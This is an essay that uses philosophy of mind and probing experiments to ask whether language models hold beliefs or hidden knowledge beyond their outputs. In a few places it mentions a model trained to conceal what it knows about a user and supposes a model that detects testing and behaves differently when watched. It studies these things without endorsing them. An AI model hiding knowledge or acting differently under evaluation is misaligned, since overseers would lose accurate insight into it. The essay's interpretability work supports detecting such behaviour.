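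Davies's remedy is to look at how the speaker revises meanings as well as loses them. If someone with a state for each word learns that *a* now refers to George, all ten sentences should change at once, whereas the speaker with the grid would have to rewrite ten cells. According to the post, this may not settle the matter, because some equivalent of the nutrients might produce the right pattern of revision too. The post concludes that tacit knowledge of this kind "isn't any form of knowledge". Whether or not that is right, patterns of loss are evidence mainly of how many inner states there are, which is a separate question from what they are about.

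### Why such states may not be beliefs

Evans did not think tacit knowledge was belief. Wright presents Evans's argument with the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous is natural but adds nothing to that description. A person who believes that something is poisonous may avoid it, warn the family, slip it to an enemy, or take small doses to build up resistance. What the person does depends on other beliefs and desires, so the belief can serve any number of projects. Tacit knowledge of an axiom about *a* serves only the project of understanding sentences that contain *a*.

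Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses the term "subdoxastic" for states that help cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples is an experiment by Béla Julesz, who showed each eye a pattern of random dots. When Julesz shifted part of one pattern sideways, viewers saw that part float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Some mechanism had measured the difference between the two images, but the viewers could not say why they saw depth.

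According to Stich, such states lack two features of ordinary belief. People normally have conscious access to what they believe and can report it. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated: almost any belief can combine with others to produce almost any further belief. Suppose someone's language system stores a grammatical rule *r*, and the person comes to believe "if *r*, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken". A linguist who explicitly believed *r* would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but this person will not, because the stored rule is not available to general reasoning.

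Researchers can test a model for integration. In the example from the opening section, Gemma 2 9B said that BMW made the B58 bus, although a probe ranked Volvo higher. A researcher could tell the model that every Volvo vehicle has a ten-year warranty and ask how long the B58's warranty lasts. If the model reliably answers such questions correctly while still naming the wrong manufacturer, the information is available for inference. If it never does, the state that the probe found looks more like the dot-measuring mechanism than like a belief.

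Stich would be more willing to call an inaccessible state a belief if some mechanism were actively blocking the person's access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. The model organism trained to deny knowing the user's gender roughly fits this description. The logic model that answers YES to everything does not, since nothing suggests that anyone trained it to suppress its verdict. By Stich's standards, the case for attributing a belief is stronger for the model organism, provided the information also affects a wide range of its other answers.

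Access and integration need not go together. A later blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who is conscious of a grammatical principle and would affirm it, but who is not disposed to draw conclusions from it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a similar, real case in language models, the "reversal curse", in which a model can state "A is B" but fails with "B is A".

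A looser standard would count far too many states as beliefs. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that any state that takes part in inference as beliefs do is itself a belief, and concluded that people have beliefs about the stimulation of their own retinas. Stich replies that inference may also involve states that are not beliefs. Nearly every hidden state in a neural network contributes to some later calculation, so a rule like Harman's could count most of these states as beliefs. Stich more usefully says that a state *represents* that *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in its causes, its inferential role or its other effects. The resemblance comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the purpose of the research.

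### Morgan's Canon

When several accounts could explain a model's behaviour, a natural choice is the one that attributes the least to it. In the study of animals, this preference is known as Morgan's canon, after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. He held that nobody should interpret an animal's activity in terms of higher psychological processes if lower ones can fairly account for it. His terrier Tony could open a garden gate, which looked like insight to anyone who hadn't seen him learn. Morgan had watched Tony's many clumsy earlier attempts and could explain the skill as the result of trial and error.

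Morgan's Canon became one of the most quoted statements in psychology, but it has drawn serious objections. One is that nobody has given a satisfactory ranking of processes from lower to higher. Another is that lower does not mean simpler. Explaining an animal's varied performance without crediting it with understanding may take dozens of separate habits, where one act of insight would be enough. Morgan saw this himself, and wrote that the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth. He later added that complex interpretations are acceptable for a species that has given independent signs of high intelligence.

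The Canon also guards only against wrongly asserting that an animal understands something. Wrongly denying it is just as much a mistake. In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick recommends accepting whichever explanation the evidence supports, and suspending judgement if it supports none. This seems right for models too. Villuri and colleagues had good reason to test whether word overlap, a "lower" explanation, accounted for the probe's success in the logic experiment, but no reason to presume that it did.

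### Counting links

Parsimony can be made more precise by counting causal links. The psychologist Neal Miller did this in *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts* (1959), using thirst in rats. Going without water, eating dry food, and being injected with salt solution each make a rat drink. The experimenter can measure the effect by how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine in the water it takes to stop it drinking. If each of the three causes acts directly on each of the three effects, there are 3 × 3 = 9 links. If all three causes act on one inner state, thirst, and thirst produces all three effects, there are 3 + 3 = 6.

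Connecting n causes directly to m effects takes n × m links, while connecting them through an inner state takes n + m. The inner state saves links only if there are at least two of each and more than two of one. With ten of each, as in Evans's example, it reduces the number of links from 100 to 20. With one cause and one effect, it takes two links where a direct connection takes one. So parsimony gives no reason to posit an inner state when there is only one kind of prompt and one kind of response.

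Drawing fewer arrows is not in itself evidence about rats. In *Ockham's Razors* (2015), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes two situations in which simplicity is relevant to what we should believe. In the first, the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable. In the second, a model with fewer adjustable numbers will probably predict new data better, because it is less able to fit accidents in the old data.

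Thirst can illustrate both. Assume for simplicity that the relations are linear. If everything passes through one inner state, then

effect of cause *i* on measure *j* = aᵢ × bⱼ

where aᵢ is how strongly the cause raises thirst, and bⱼ is how strongly thirst raises the measure. Suppose that a day without water raises drinking by 4 units and bar-pressing by 2, and that a salt injection raises drinking by 6. The injection must then raise bar-pressing by 3. The model with nine direct links allows any value, so it spreads its bets, and a result close to 3 is more probable if there is one inner state.

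The direct model has nine adjustable numbers. The thirst model has six, but effectively only five, because doubling every a and halving every b leaves its predictions unchanged. Akaike's criterion, a standard estimate of how well a model will predict new data, subtracts the number of adjustable numbers from the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observations. If the two models are otherwise alike, the direct model's logarithm must exceed the thirst model's by more than four for it to score higher.

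An explanation that relies on a single inner state can fail this test. In 1950 Miller and two colleagues reported that rats with damage to the hypothalamus ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but worked less hard to get it. A single quantity called hunger can't explain both results, because it would have to be higher and lower than normal at once. MacCorquodale and Meehl saw the same risk in Hull's theory, which made the speed, probability and persistence of a response all depend on one quantity. If the theory is right, the three must be perfectly correlated apart from measurement error.

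An inner state that carries all the influence also makes a stronger prediction. Hold it fixed, and the causes should tell one nothing more about the effects:

P(effect | inner state, cause) = P(effect | inner state)

If water deprivation affects drinking only through thirst, then among equally thirsty rats, those that have gone longer without water should drink no more than the others. Philosophers say that the inner state *screens off* the causes from the effects. In *Black Box Inference* (1998), Sober proposed a procedure for testing models with an intervening variable against models without one, so that the choice doesn't have to depend on how the diagrams look.

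Suppose a researcher suspects that a model registers when someone is testing it. The clues might be invented company names, a suspiciously convenient temptation, or the format of a known benchmark. In response, the model might refuse more requests, check its work more often, and avoid shortcuts. If each clue changes all three behaviours in the same proportions, one inner state is a better explanation than nine separate links between clues and behaviours. A single state is a poor explanation if invented names affect only refusals and the benchmark format affects only shortcuts, however natural it may be to say that the model "knows".

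In a network, the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer together always screen off the prompt from the next-token logits, because the later layers compute from nothing else. The screening prediction is therefore informative only for a small part of those states, such as one direction. It can fail there because attention updates bring in the same information from other tokens.

### Apes that read minds, or behaviour

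The dispute about models may most closely resemble the one about whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know. In an experiment that Hare, Call, Agnetta and Tomasello published in 2000, a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinates went for the hidden piece more often, as they should if they understood what the dominant could see.

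The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied in *Chimpanzee Minds* (2003) that a rule about behaviour would be enough. A subordinate might have learned to keep away from food that a dominant has faced, without any concept of seeing. This difficulty is general, because a chimpanzee has to work out what another animal sees from visible facts, such as where its head is pointing, and a sceptic can always argue that the chimpanzee is responding directly to those facts.

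Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who studies primates, answered in 1996 with an argument like Miller's. If many different cues lead to many different responses, it is simpler for the animal to class the situations together as cases of *seeing* than to keep a separate rule for each pair. This is a good argument for some inner state. But a sceptic can accept that the state exists and dispute its content, because classing the same situations as "the dominant has a clear line to the food" would need the same number of links to cues and responses.

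To separate the two descriptions, researchers need a case where they lead to different predictions. In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested using the animal's own experience, and Kano and colleagues did this with great apes in 2019. Some apes learned at first hand that a new barrier was opaque, while others learned that one that looked identical from a distance was see-through. All of them then watched a film in which a man saw an object being hidden, then went behind such a barrier while someone moved the object and then took it away. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked towards the place where he would wrongly expect to find the object. Both groups saw the man behave in the same way, so a rule about his visible behaviour alone would not predict the difference. A sceptic can still propose a rule that links the ape's own past view to other animals' later movements,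 though such a rule looks much like an understanding of seeing.

Claims about models can reach the same impasse. The state that a probe finds could represent truth or merely popular opinion, and the vault problem has the same form. Only cases where truth and popular opinion differ, such as when a common misconception contradicts a little-known fact, can help show which one the state represents.

### What changes when the inside is open

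Researchers can run unusually direct versions of Evans's tests on neural networks. They can record a hidden state, copy it from one run into another, or change it and run the same prompt again. By contrast, nobody could hold a rat's thirst exactly constant, and Evans could only imagine a speaker losing a single word.

Othello-GPT is a small network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how probes recovered whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and how changing the hidden states changed the moves that the network predicted. Othello games begin with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training data, the network did equally well in those games, which it could not have done from a list of memorised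 positions.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained another network to add numbers as on a clock face, and it fitted each of Evans's two theories in turn. At first it got all its training examples right but did badly on new sums, as a memorised list would. Much later in training it learned a general method, began to answer new sums correctly, and lost the parts that had memorised the examples.

Even with complete access to a network, its organisation is not always clear. Goldstein and Levinstein also report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses its moves partly by thousands of narrow rules. They think this may make its behaviour look less psychological, because no small set of principles governs how the network uses what it represents. Wright's worry applies here too, even though the network's numbers can all be inspected and the posit is therefore not unobservable. Calling some of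 those numbers knowledge that a square is black is still an inference from what they do.

### Whether models have beliefs

Philosophers who have looked at this evidence disagree about how much can be inferred from it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from theories of mental representation: a state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and owe its role to some process of selection. They leave open whether models also have beliefs and desires, because on most theories this depends on stable dispositions to act.

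The answer then depends on the theory of belief. For an *interpretationist*, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by beliefs and desires, whatever is happening inside. A *representationalist* requires an internal state that represents the fact and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representationalist's question to be easier to settle, because behavioural evidence about models is limited and access to their internals is perfect. Probes are mainly useful to representationalists, since a strict interpretationist would say that a model does not believe a fact that shows up in its hidden states but never in its behaviour.

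David Chalmers is more willing to use the vocabulary. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should try to describe AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he offers the more cautious term *quasi-believes*. A system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Much of the research on latent knowledge could adopt this term without losing any results. It would fit when a model acts on a secret, but not when only a probe can find the fact.

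In *Talking About Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it predicts sequences of words. In his view, a model can register that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi is. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to arguments of this type that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words. Some grasp of physics, for example, helps in predicting the next line of a physics textbook. The Othello experiment shows that training on prediction can produce such representations, at least in a small and orderly world. It does not refute Shanahan, who could accept that the model has the representation and still deny that this amounts to knowledge.

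Shanahan's objection from instability is harder to answer, and Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, so it is hard to see its outputs as coming from one agent with settled views. They sketch two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, in which case anyone claiming that "the model" knows something would have to specify the conversation. Or the model might have one stable set of beliefs even though its answers change, in which case the changes would be evidence of lying.

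The second reply could easily become unfalsifiable. It would need evidence other than the changing answers, such as an internal state that stays the same when the wording changes and predicts what the model does next. Smolin and Wilder's test gives some behavioural evidence of stability, which is much stronger for highly capable models than for weak ones. If that trend continues, the objection from instability should weaken as models improve, though 16 prompts about one kidney patient cover only a small fraction of the conversations a user might start.

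## Checking what the output probabilities already show

A yes-or-no answer depends both on how the logit margin orders the cases and on where zero, the cut-off between YES and NO, falls among them. Some of the instability in models' answers comes from shifts in the margins relative to that cut-off. A bathroom scale that reads ten kilograms too high still puts a family in the right order by weight, but it overstates everyone's weight. Similarly, a model can give valid conclusions larger margins than invalid ones and still answer YES to everything, or NO to everything after a change of wording.

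A researcher can see such an ordering in the logits without access to the hidden states, although the printed answers don't show it.

### Five checks on the output

1. Sample many answers to the same question and count how often the right one appears. Record the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, because a low temperature can make an unlikely answer vanish.

2. Force a choice by comparing only the logits of the permitted answers. In the logic experiment of Villuri and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. It scored 84.8 percent when those replies counted as errors, and 94.3 percent under a forced choice.

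3. Record the size of the margin as well as which answer won. Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "YES" and "Yes", so Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up their probabilities:

   p(YES) = probability of all YES tokens / (probability of all YES tokens + probability of all NO tokens)

If a commercial service shows only the top twenty tokens and no form of NO is among them, the formula gives exactly 1, which is only an upper bound on p(YES).

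4. Show the model a proposed answer and ask whether it is correct, then read the probability that it replies "True" or "correct". This score, usually called P(True), can be high for an answer the model would hardly ever produce, just as people can recognise a name they could not recall.

5. Refit the threshold. Choose the cut-off that works best on some labelled cases and test it on others. If half the cases are known to be valid, the median margin can serve as the cut-off, and no labels are needed.

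The last check requires a cut-off that can be moved, so it doesn't apply to open questions such as "Who wrote this book?" The best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from such questions.

### The strongest case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues chose four kinds of fact: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for, and who wrote a book. Such facts are hard to guess and usually have one right answer. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 1,683 to 1,770 questions each. For every question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. The model did not produce the right answer on 64 percent of questions, so they added it by hand.

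A larger language model from another family graded the answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its grades themselves and estimated that 91 to 100 percent of the answers it marked correct were correct, depending on the kind of fact.

They then ranked the candidate answers to each question by three external scores. The first was the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second adjusted that probability for length, since a long name tends to score lower because it has more tokens to multiply. The third was P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it read the question and a candidate answer.

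Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, pairing each right answer with a wrong one that the model produced at high temperature. If they had used questions the model got wrong, the probe might have learned to detect questions the model couldn't answer instead of learning to tell one answer from another.

The probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in more pairs than any external score did, for every model and every kind of fact. On average, it ranked 40 percent more pairs correctly than the best external score, with leads of 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama. For example, if the best external score ranked 50 percent of pairs correctly, a 40 percent lead would mean the probe ranked 70 percent correctly. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the lead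 for the larger Qwen3-32B was 12.5 percent.

P(True) was the best external score in every comparison. Llama's gap is small because of P(True); the probe beat Llama's other two scores by much more. If the researchers had looked only at the probability of generating each answer, they would have attributed far more hidden knowledge to Llama.

The most striking cases are the 9 percent of questions on which the probe ranked the right answer first even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples. On 7.2 percent of questions, the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent. Such missing answers limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Adding them to the candidates would have raised the accuracy of choosing with the probe from 23.7 to 32.0 percent.

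Gekhman and colleagues describe such cases as perfect knowledge, which seems too strong. In a separate check, the probe classified one right and one wrong answer per question and was correct 64 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A noisy score can also put the right answer first by luck. A random ranking would do so one time in eleven with ten distinct wrong candidates, but almost never with several hundred.

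The right answer may also differ from the other candidates in a way unrelated to the question. It is always a real person or company, whereas some of the names a model samples at random may be garbled or invented. Adding the right answer from a different question of the same kind to the candidates would test this. If the probe often ranked that answer first too, it would be detecting real names.

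### A model that always answers YES

In an experiment published in September 2026, Villuri and colleagues showed that a seemingly enormous gap can mostly disappear when measured at the logits. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 600 million parameters. The 1,200 problems came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, with one valid and one invalid conclusion per version. Most of the invalid conclusions reversed the valid one, for example by adding "not".

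The printed answers are all YES, so they carry no information. Changing the order in which the prompt offered YES and NO made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, so that NO became the right reply to a valid conclusion, accuracy fell to 38 percent.

All 1,200 margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. They still had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. The printed answers have an AUC of 0.5, so the probe improves on them by 0.464. The margins alone improve on them by 0.387, about five-sixths as much.

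Villuri and colleagues then replaced the threshold of zero with the one that worked best on 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this for every structure. The new threshold averaged 2.93, so YES had to be about 19 times as probable as NO to count as a yes. For example, if two valid conclusions had margins of 3.6 and 3.1 and two invalid ones had 2.7 and 2.2, a threshold of zero would give four YES answers, while a threshold of 2.93 would get all four right. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 50 to 81.0 percent. Using the median margin as the threshold also gave 81.0 percent.

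A trained correction is evidence about the model even though the researchers supplied it, because the correction is a single number and can't contain the answers to 1,200 logic problems. It can only divide an ordering the model has already produced, so the model must have distinguished most valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The four worked examples that raised accuracy to 82 percent also mainly moved the cut-off. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Someone who saw only the improvement might think instead that the examples had taught the model some logic or led it to reveal what it knew. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2 percent, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the extra text probably let the model work out something new.

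One well-known correction, which estimates a model's bias by replacing the real question with a meaningless placeholder, failed here. It reached only 55.9 percent, and its estimates depended heavily on which placeholder was used. It is therefore better to refit a threshold on real items, and to do so for each prompt, because thresholds carried over only partly from one wording to another.

The researchers also varied the prompt for five models from three families, giving 90 model-prompt combinations that used ordinary answer words such as YES and NO. Accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the distance grew. The ordering of the conclusions changed much less than the accuracy did. This answers part of Shanahan's objection from instability, at least for yes-or-no questions, because much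 of the effect of changing the wording was to move the cut-off.

Qwen3-0.6B was biased towards YES even before the training that rewards agreeable replies. The version from before that training answered YES to nearly everything, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance. One is *miscalibration*, where the margin orders the cases well but nearly all of them fall on one side of the threshold. Changing the threshold should then fix the answers, as should a prompt that brings the margins back towards zero.

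In *concealment*, which does not have to be intentional, a probe can recover the verdict but the margin's AUC is close to 0.5. The hidden states contain the verdict, but the final step that converts them into logits does not preserve it. Moving the threshold should not help, because valid and invalid cases are mixed on both sides of any cut-off.

If neither the probe nor the margin does much better than chance, Villuri and colleagues call the result *absence*, meaning there is nothing a linear probe can recover.

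Their results, with all scores measured on problems of a kind left out of the probe's training, were as follows.

| Task and model size | Printed answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6 billion parameters | 50% right, all YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 4 billion | 93.2% right | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, 8 billion | 84.8% right | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Short ant paths, 0.6 billion | all YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
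| Long ant paths, 0.6 billion | all YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The ant problems test whether the method gives a negative result when there is no knowledge to find. The false positions proposed in them are the true end points of other problems with the same number of moves, so a position alone gives no clue to whether it is correct, and a probe trained only on the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, both the margin and the probe scored close to chance, as they should if the model can't follow the path.

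The result was different for paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow. The probe's AUC was 0.118 higher than the margin's, a larger gap than on any of the logic problems. A new threshold for the margin would help little, because with an AUC of 0.587 it barely separates the cases. This is the closest the study comes to finding real concealment, although the probe was far from accurate.

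On the logic problems, the probe's lead shrank as the models got larger, to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The 8-billion model's printed answers were worse than the 4-billion model's mainly because of formatting, as 113 of its replies contained neither permitted word.

One result fits none of the three categories. The researchers told the models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. An AUC far below 0.5 is as informative as one far above it, because the logits still separate valid from invalid conclusions, only in reverse order. No threshold can correct the reversal, and someone who checked only whether the AUC was high would have wrongly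 concluded that the logits did not contain the verdict.

The visible text can also help show whether an answer is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a predictor that used ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. Wrong answers were often fragments, so a reader could see that something was wrong without looking inside the model.

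These experiments used artificial problems in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They show that a threshold can account for most of an apparent gap, but not how often it does.

### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

Researchers commonly measure a model's preference on multiple-choice questions in two ways. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options, and each option's score is the probability of its text as a continuation. In lettered scoring, the prompt also lists the options with letters attached, and each option's score is the probability of its letter. Both methods use only output probabilities, but they can rank the options differently, so a probe that beats one may not beat the other.

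Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared cloze scoring with a method based on hidden states. They used fifty questions to calculate the average difference between the hidden states that follow right answers and those that follow wrong ones. They then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in the direction of that difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method was more accurate than cloze scoring in all five models they tested, by 9.7 to 32 percentage points. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 48 to 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect.

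That conclusion depends on which method of reading the output is used as the baseline. A direction could beat cloze scoring and still do worse than lettered scoring.

Cloze scoring is a weak baseline because the probability of an answer's text depends on how common its words are and how many other ways there are to say the same thing, as well as on whether it is true. Lettered scoring avoids most of this problem and lets the model compare the options directly. But it can also mislead, as the backwards "A" and "B" answers in the logic experiment show, so it is safer to try several arrangements and choose the best one using separate questions.

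The direction's advantage over cloze scoring was largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Across the five models, cloze scoring got 29 to 40 percent of these questions right, while a direction computed from fifty TruthfulQA questions got 72 to 81 percent. One would most expect a model's internal representations to be more accurate than its output probabilities on such questions, since a widely repeated falsehood can be a very probable continuation.

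But the direction may reflect something more superficial. In the three smaller models, a direction computed from science questions improved on cloze scoring by only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 38 to 45 for one computed from TruthfulQA itself. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. The true answers in TruthfulQA may instead share a style, perhaps a more cautious one, which fifty examples are enough to reveal. Fitting a direction to the answers without their questions would help decide between these explanations.

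Using the direction to choose among a model's own answers did not improve accuracy. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to pick one of five generated answers to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for greedy decoding. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7 percent. They attribute the result to the difference in format between the long generated answers and the short ones used to compute the direction.

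A stricter approach is to combine all the information in the output into one predictor, then measure how much adding the hidden states improves it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) does this for two models on cybersecurity questions. The baseline predictor used the question, the answer's wording and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated samples. Adding hidden states raised the AUC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

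The first figure is small partly because the baseline left little room for improvement. In the open-ended task, models had to give official identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an error meant naming one that does not exist. For one of the models, predicting errors from the named identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The multiple-choice result is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states added 0.060 when the baseline included the text of the chosen option, but 0.039 when it also included the model's full response, so the richer baseline removed about a third of the apparent advantage.

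*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports a similar result using a different method. Across 14 models, controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3 percent of the probes' signal, and predictors based on the output could not recover the remainder. It is therefore fair to say that the signal in these results is mostly, but not entirely, in the output.

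### Small leads can matter

An AUC averages a score's performance over every possible cutoff, so it can hide a difference between scores at the cutoff someone actually uses. For example, a company that can afford to have people check only one in twenty of a model's answers needs a score whose lowest-ranked answers are wrong, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

Gulati and Wunder studied this situation with three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved math problems from two collections and then judged its own solutions. The researchers compared p(YES) with a probe trained on internal activations from the same judgement. When they selected the 5 percent of answers with the lowest scores under each method, the probe caught more of the errors than p(YES) did in all six combinations of model and collection. The difference ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a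 median of 7.4.

In one combination, the two scores' AUCs were too close to tell apart, yet the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Changing the threshold could not have closed that gap, because the selection used only the order of the scores. Villuri and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Their 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 logic problems wrongly, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63.4 percent of them, although its overall lead was only 0.010.

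Gulati and Wunder do not claim to have found hidden knowledge. Their probe learned from labelled examples of the same task, while p(YES) had no training, and the probe's AUC fell whenever they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other. They also point out that a probe trained on correctness might be tracking the judge's belief, since that belief is usually correct. Their result is a good reason to use a probe to choose which answers to check, but it is weaker evidence that the model knows more than its output shows.

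### What survives of Gekhman's result

A misplaced threshold does not explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. They compared candidate answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every candidate's score does not change their order. In the Volvo example, "BMW" was far more probable than "Volvo", and moving the threshold cannot reverse that. Villuri's correction fixes a misplaced threshold in a model that ranks cases correctly, but in Gekhman's experiment the external scores put the answers in the wrong order.

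The choice of external scores is a more serious weakness, since Gekhman's definition covers every possible external score and the researchers tried only three. For P(True), the best of the three, they showed the model one candidate answer at a time, so it never compared "BMW" with "Volvo" directly. Presenting the candidates in a lettered list, or in pairs if there were too many for a list, might have produced a better ranking, but this would need to be tested on the same questions.

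The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled questions, which the three external scores did not use. A fairer comparison would use the same questions to weight the three scores and combine them into one baseline. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that such a baseline would reduce the probe's lead without removing it, but they tested error detection across questions rather than ranking answers to one question.

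The answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples show that the model hardly ever *generates* some facts that its hidden states help to identify. Those facts may still be reflected in other output probabilities, such as P(True), because the 9 percent count includes answers whether or not P(True) failed on them. In the Volvo example, the model never generated "Volvo Buses", but when that answer was proposed, its P(True) was 0.980, level with "BMW Group" and above every other candidate.

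A different prompt might also bring such answers out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at hidden states. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent without a chance to reason first. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may often draw out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

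Whether the gap closes as models grow is unclear. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen had about the same relative gap as the much smaller Llama, and the relative gap differed fourfold between models of similar size. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on facts the models had certainly seen. On facts from the web, a linear probe scored 83 percent and the printed answers 70 percent at 7 billion parameters. At 32 billion, the probe scored 78 percent and the printed answers 80 percent. With five examples in the prompt, however, the probe again scored higher at 32 billion, by 85 percent to 80. The two scores may not be on the same scale, since the probe's score measures how well it separates right from wrong, while the score for printed answers measures how often the model picks the right option.

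Gekhman and colleagues have good evidence that a linear probe ranks answers better than three standard output scores do in four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their experiment doesn't show that no output score could match the probe. The most direct way to test that broader claim would be to rerun their questions with lettered comparisons and a trained combination of output scores.

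## Reading hidden states with probes

A probe has to beat the logit margin and the other output scores before its success can count as evidence of something the output leaves out. Even then, it may score higher because of its own training, the wording of the questions or the choice of labels. Most of the work in a good probing experiment goes into ruling out these explanations.

### Training and testing

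To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on examples with known labels and records a hidden state for each one, always from the same layer and the same place in the text. The most common kind of probe, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is the constant. If w·h + b is 0, the probability p is 0.5, and if it is 2, p is 0.88. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to raise p on the positive examples and lower it on the negative ones.

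The probe must then be tested on new examples, because a hidden state contains so many numbers that fitting the training examples proves little. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers each, on 784 questions. With more numbers than questions, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Kazei therefore compressed each hidden state to 16 numbers, divided the questions into five parts, and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four.

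A lucky choice of layer can also inflate a result. Bhandari, M R and colleagues avoided this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) by using a separate set of questions to choose the layer, then keeping that layer for every test.

The choice of token affects what a probe can show. A probe applied at the end of a question, before the model has written anything, can predict whether the model will answer correctly, which depends a good deal on how hard the question is. A probe applied at the end of a proposed answer can compare several answers to the same question, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. That comparison is a much more direct test of whether the model knows the fact.

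### An attempt to do without labels

People cannot label questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get around this with logic. Someone who doesn't know whether a statement is true still knows that it and its negation can't both be true.

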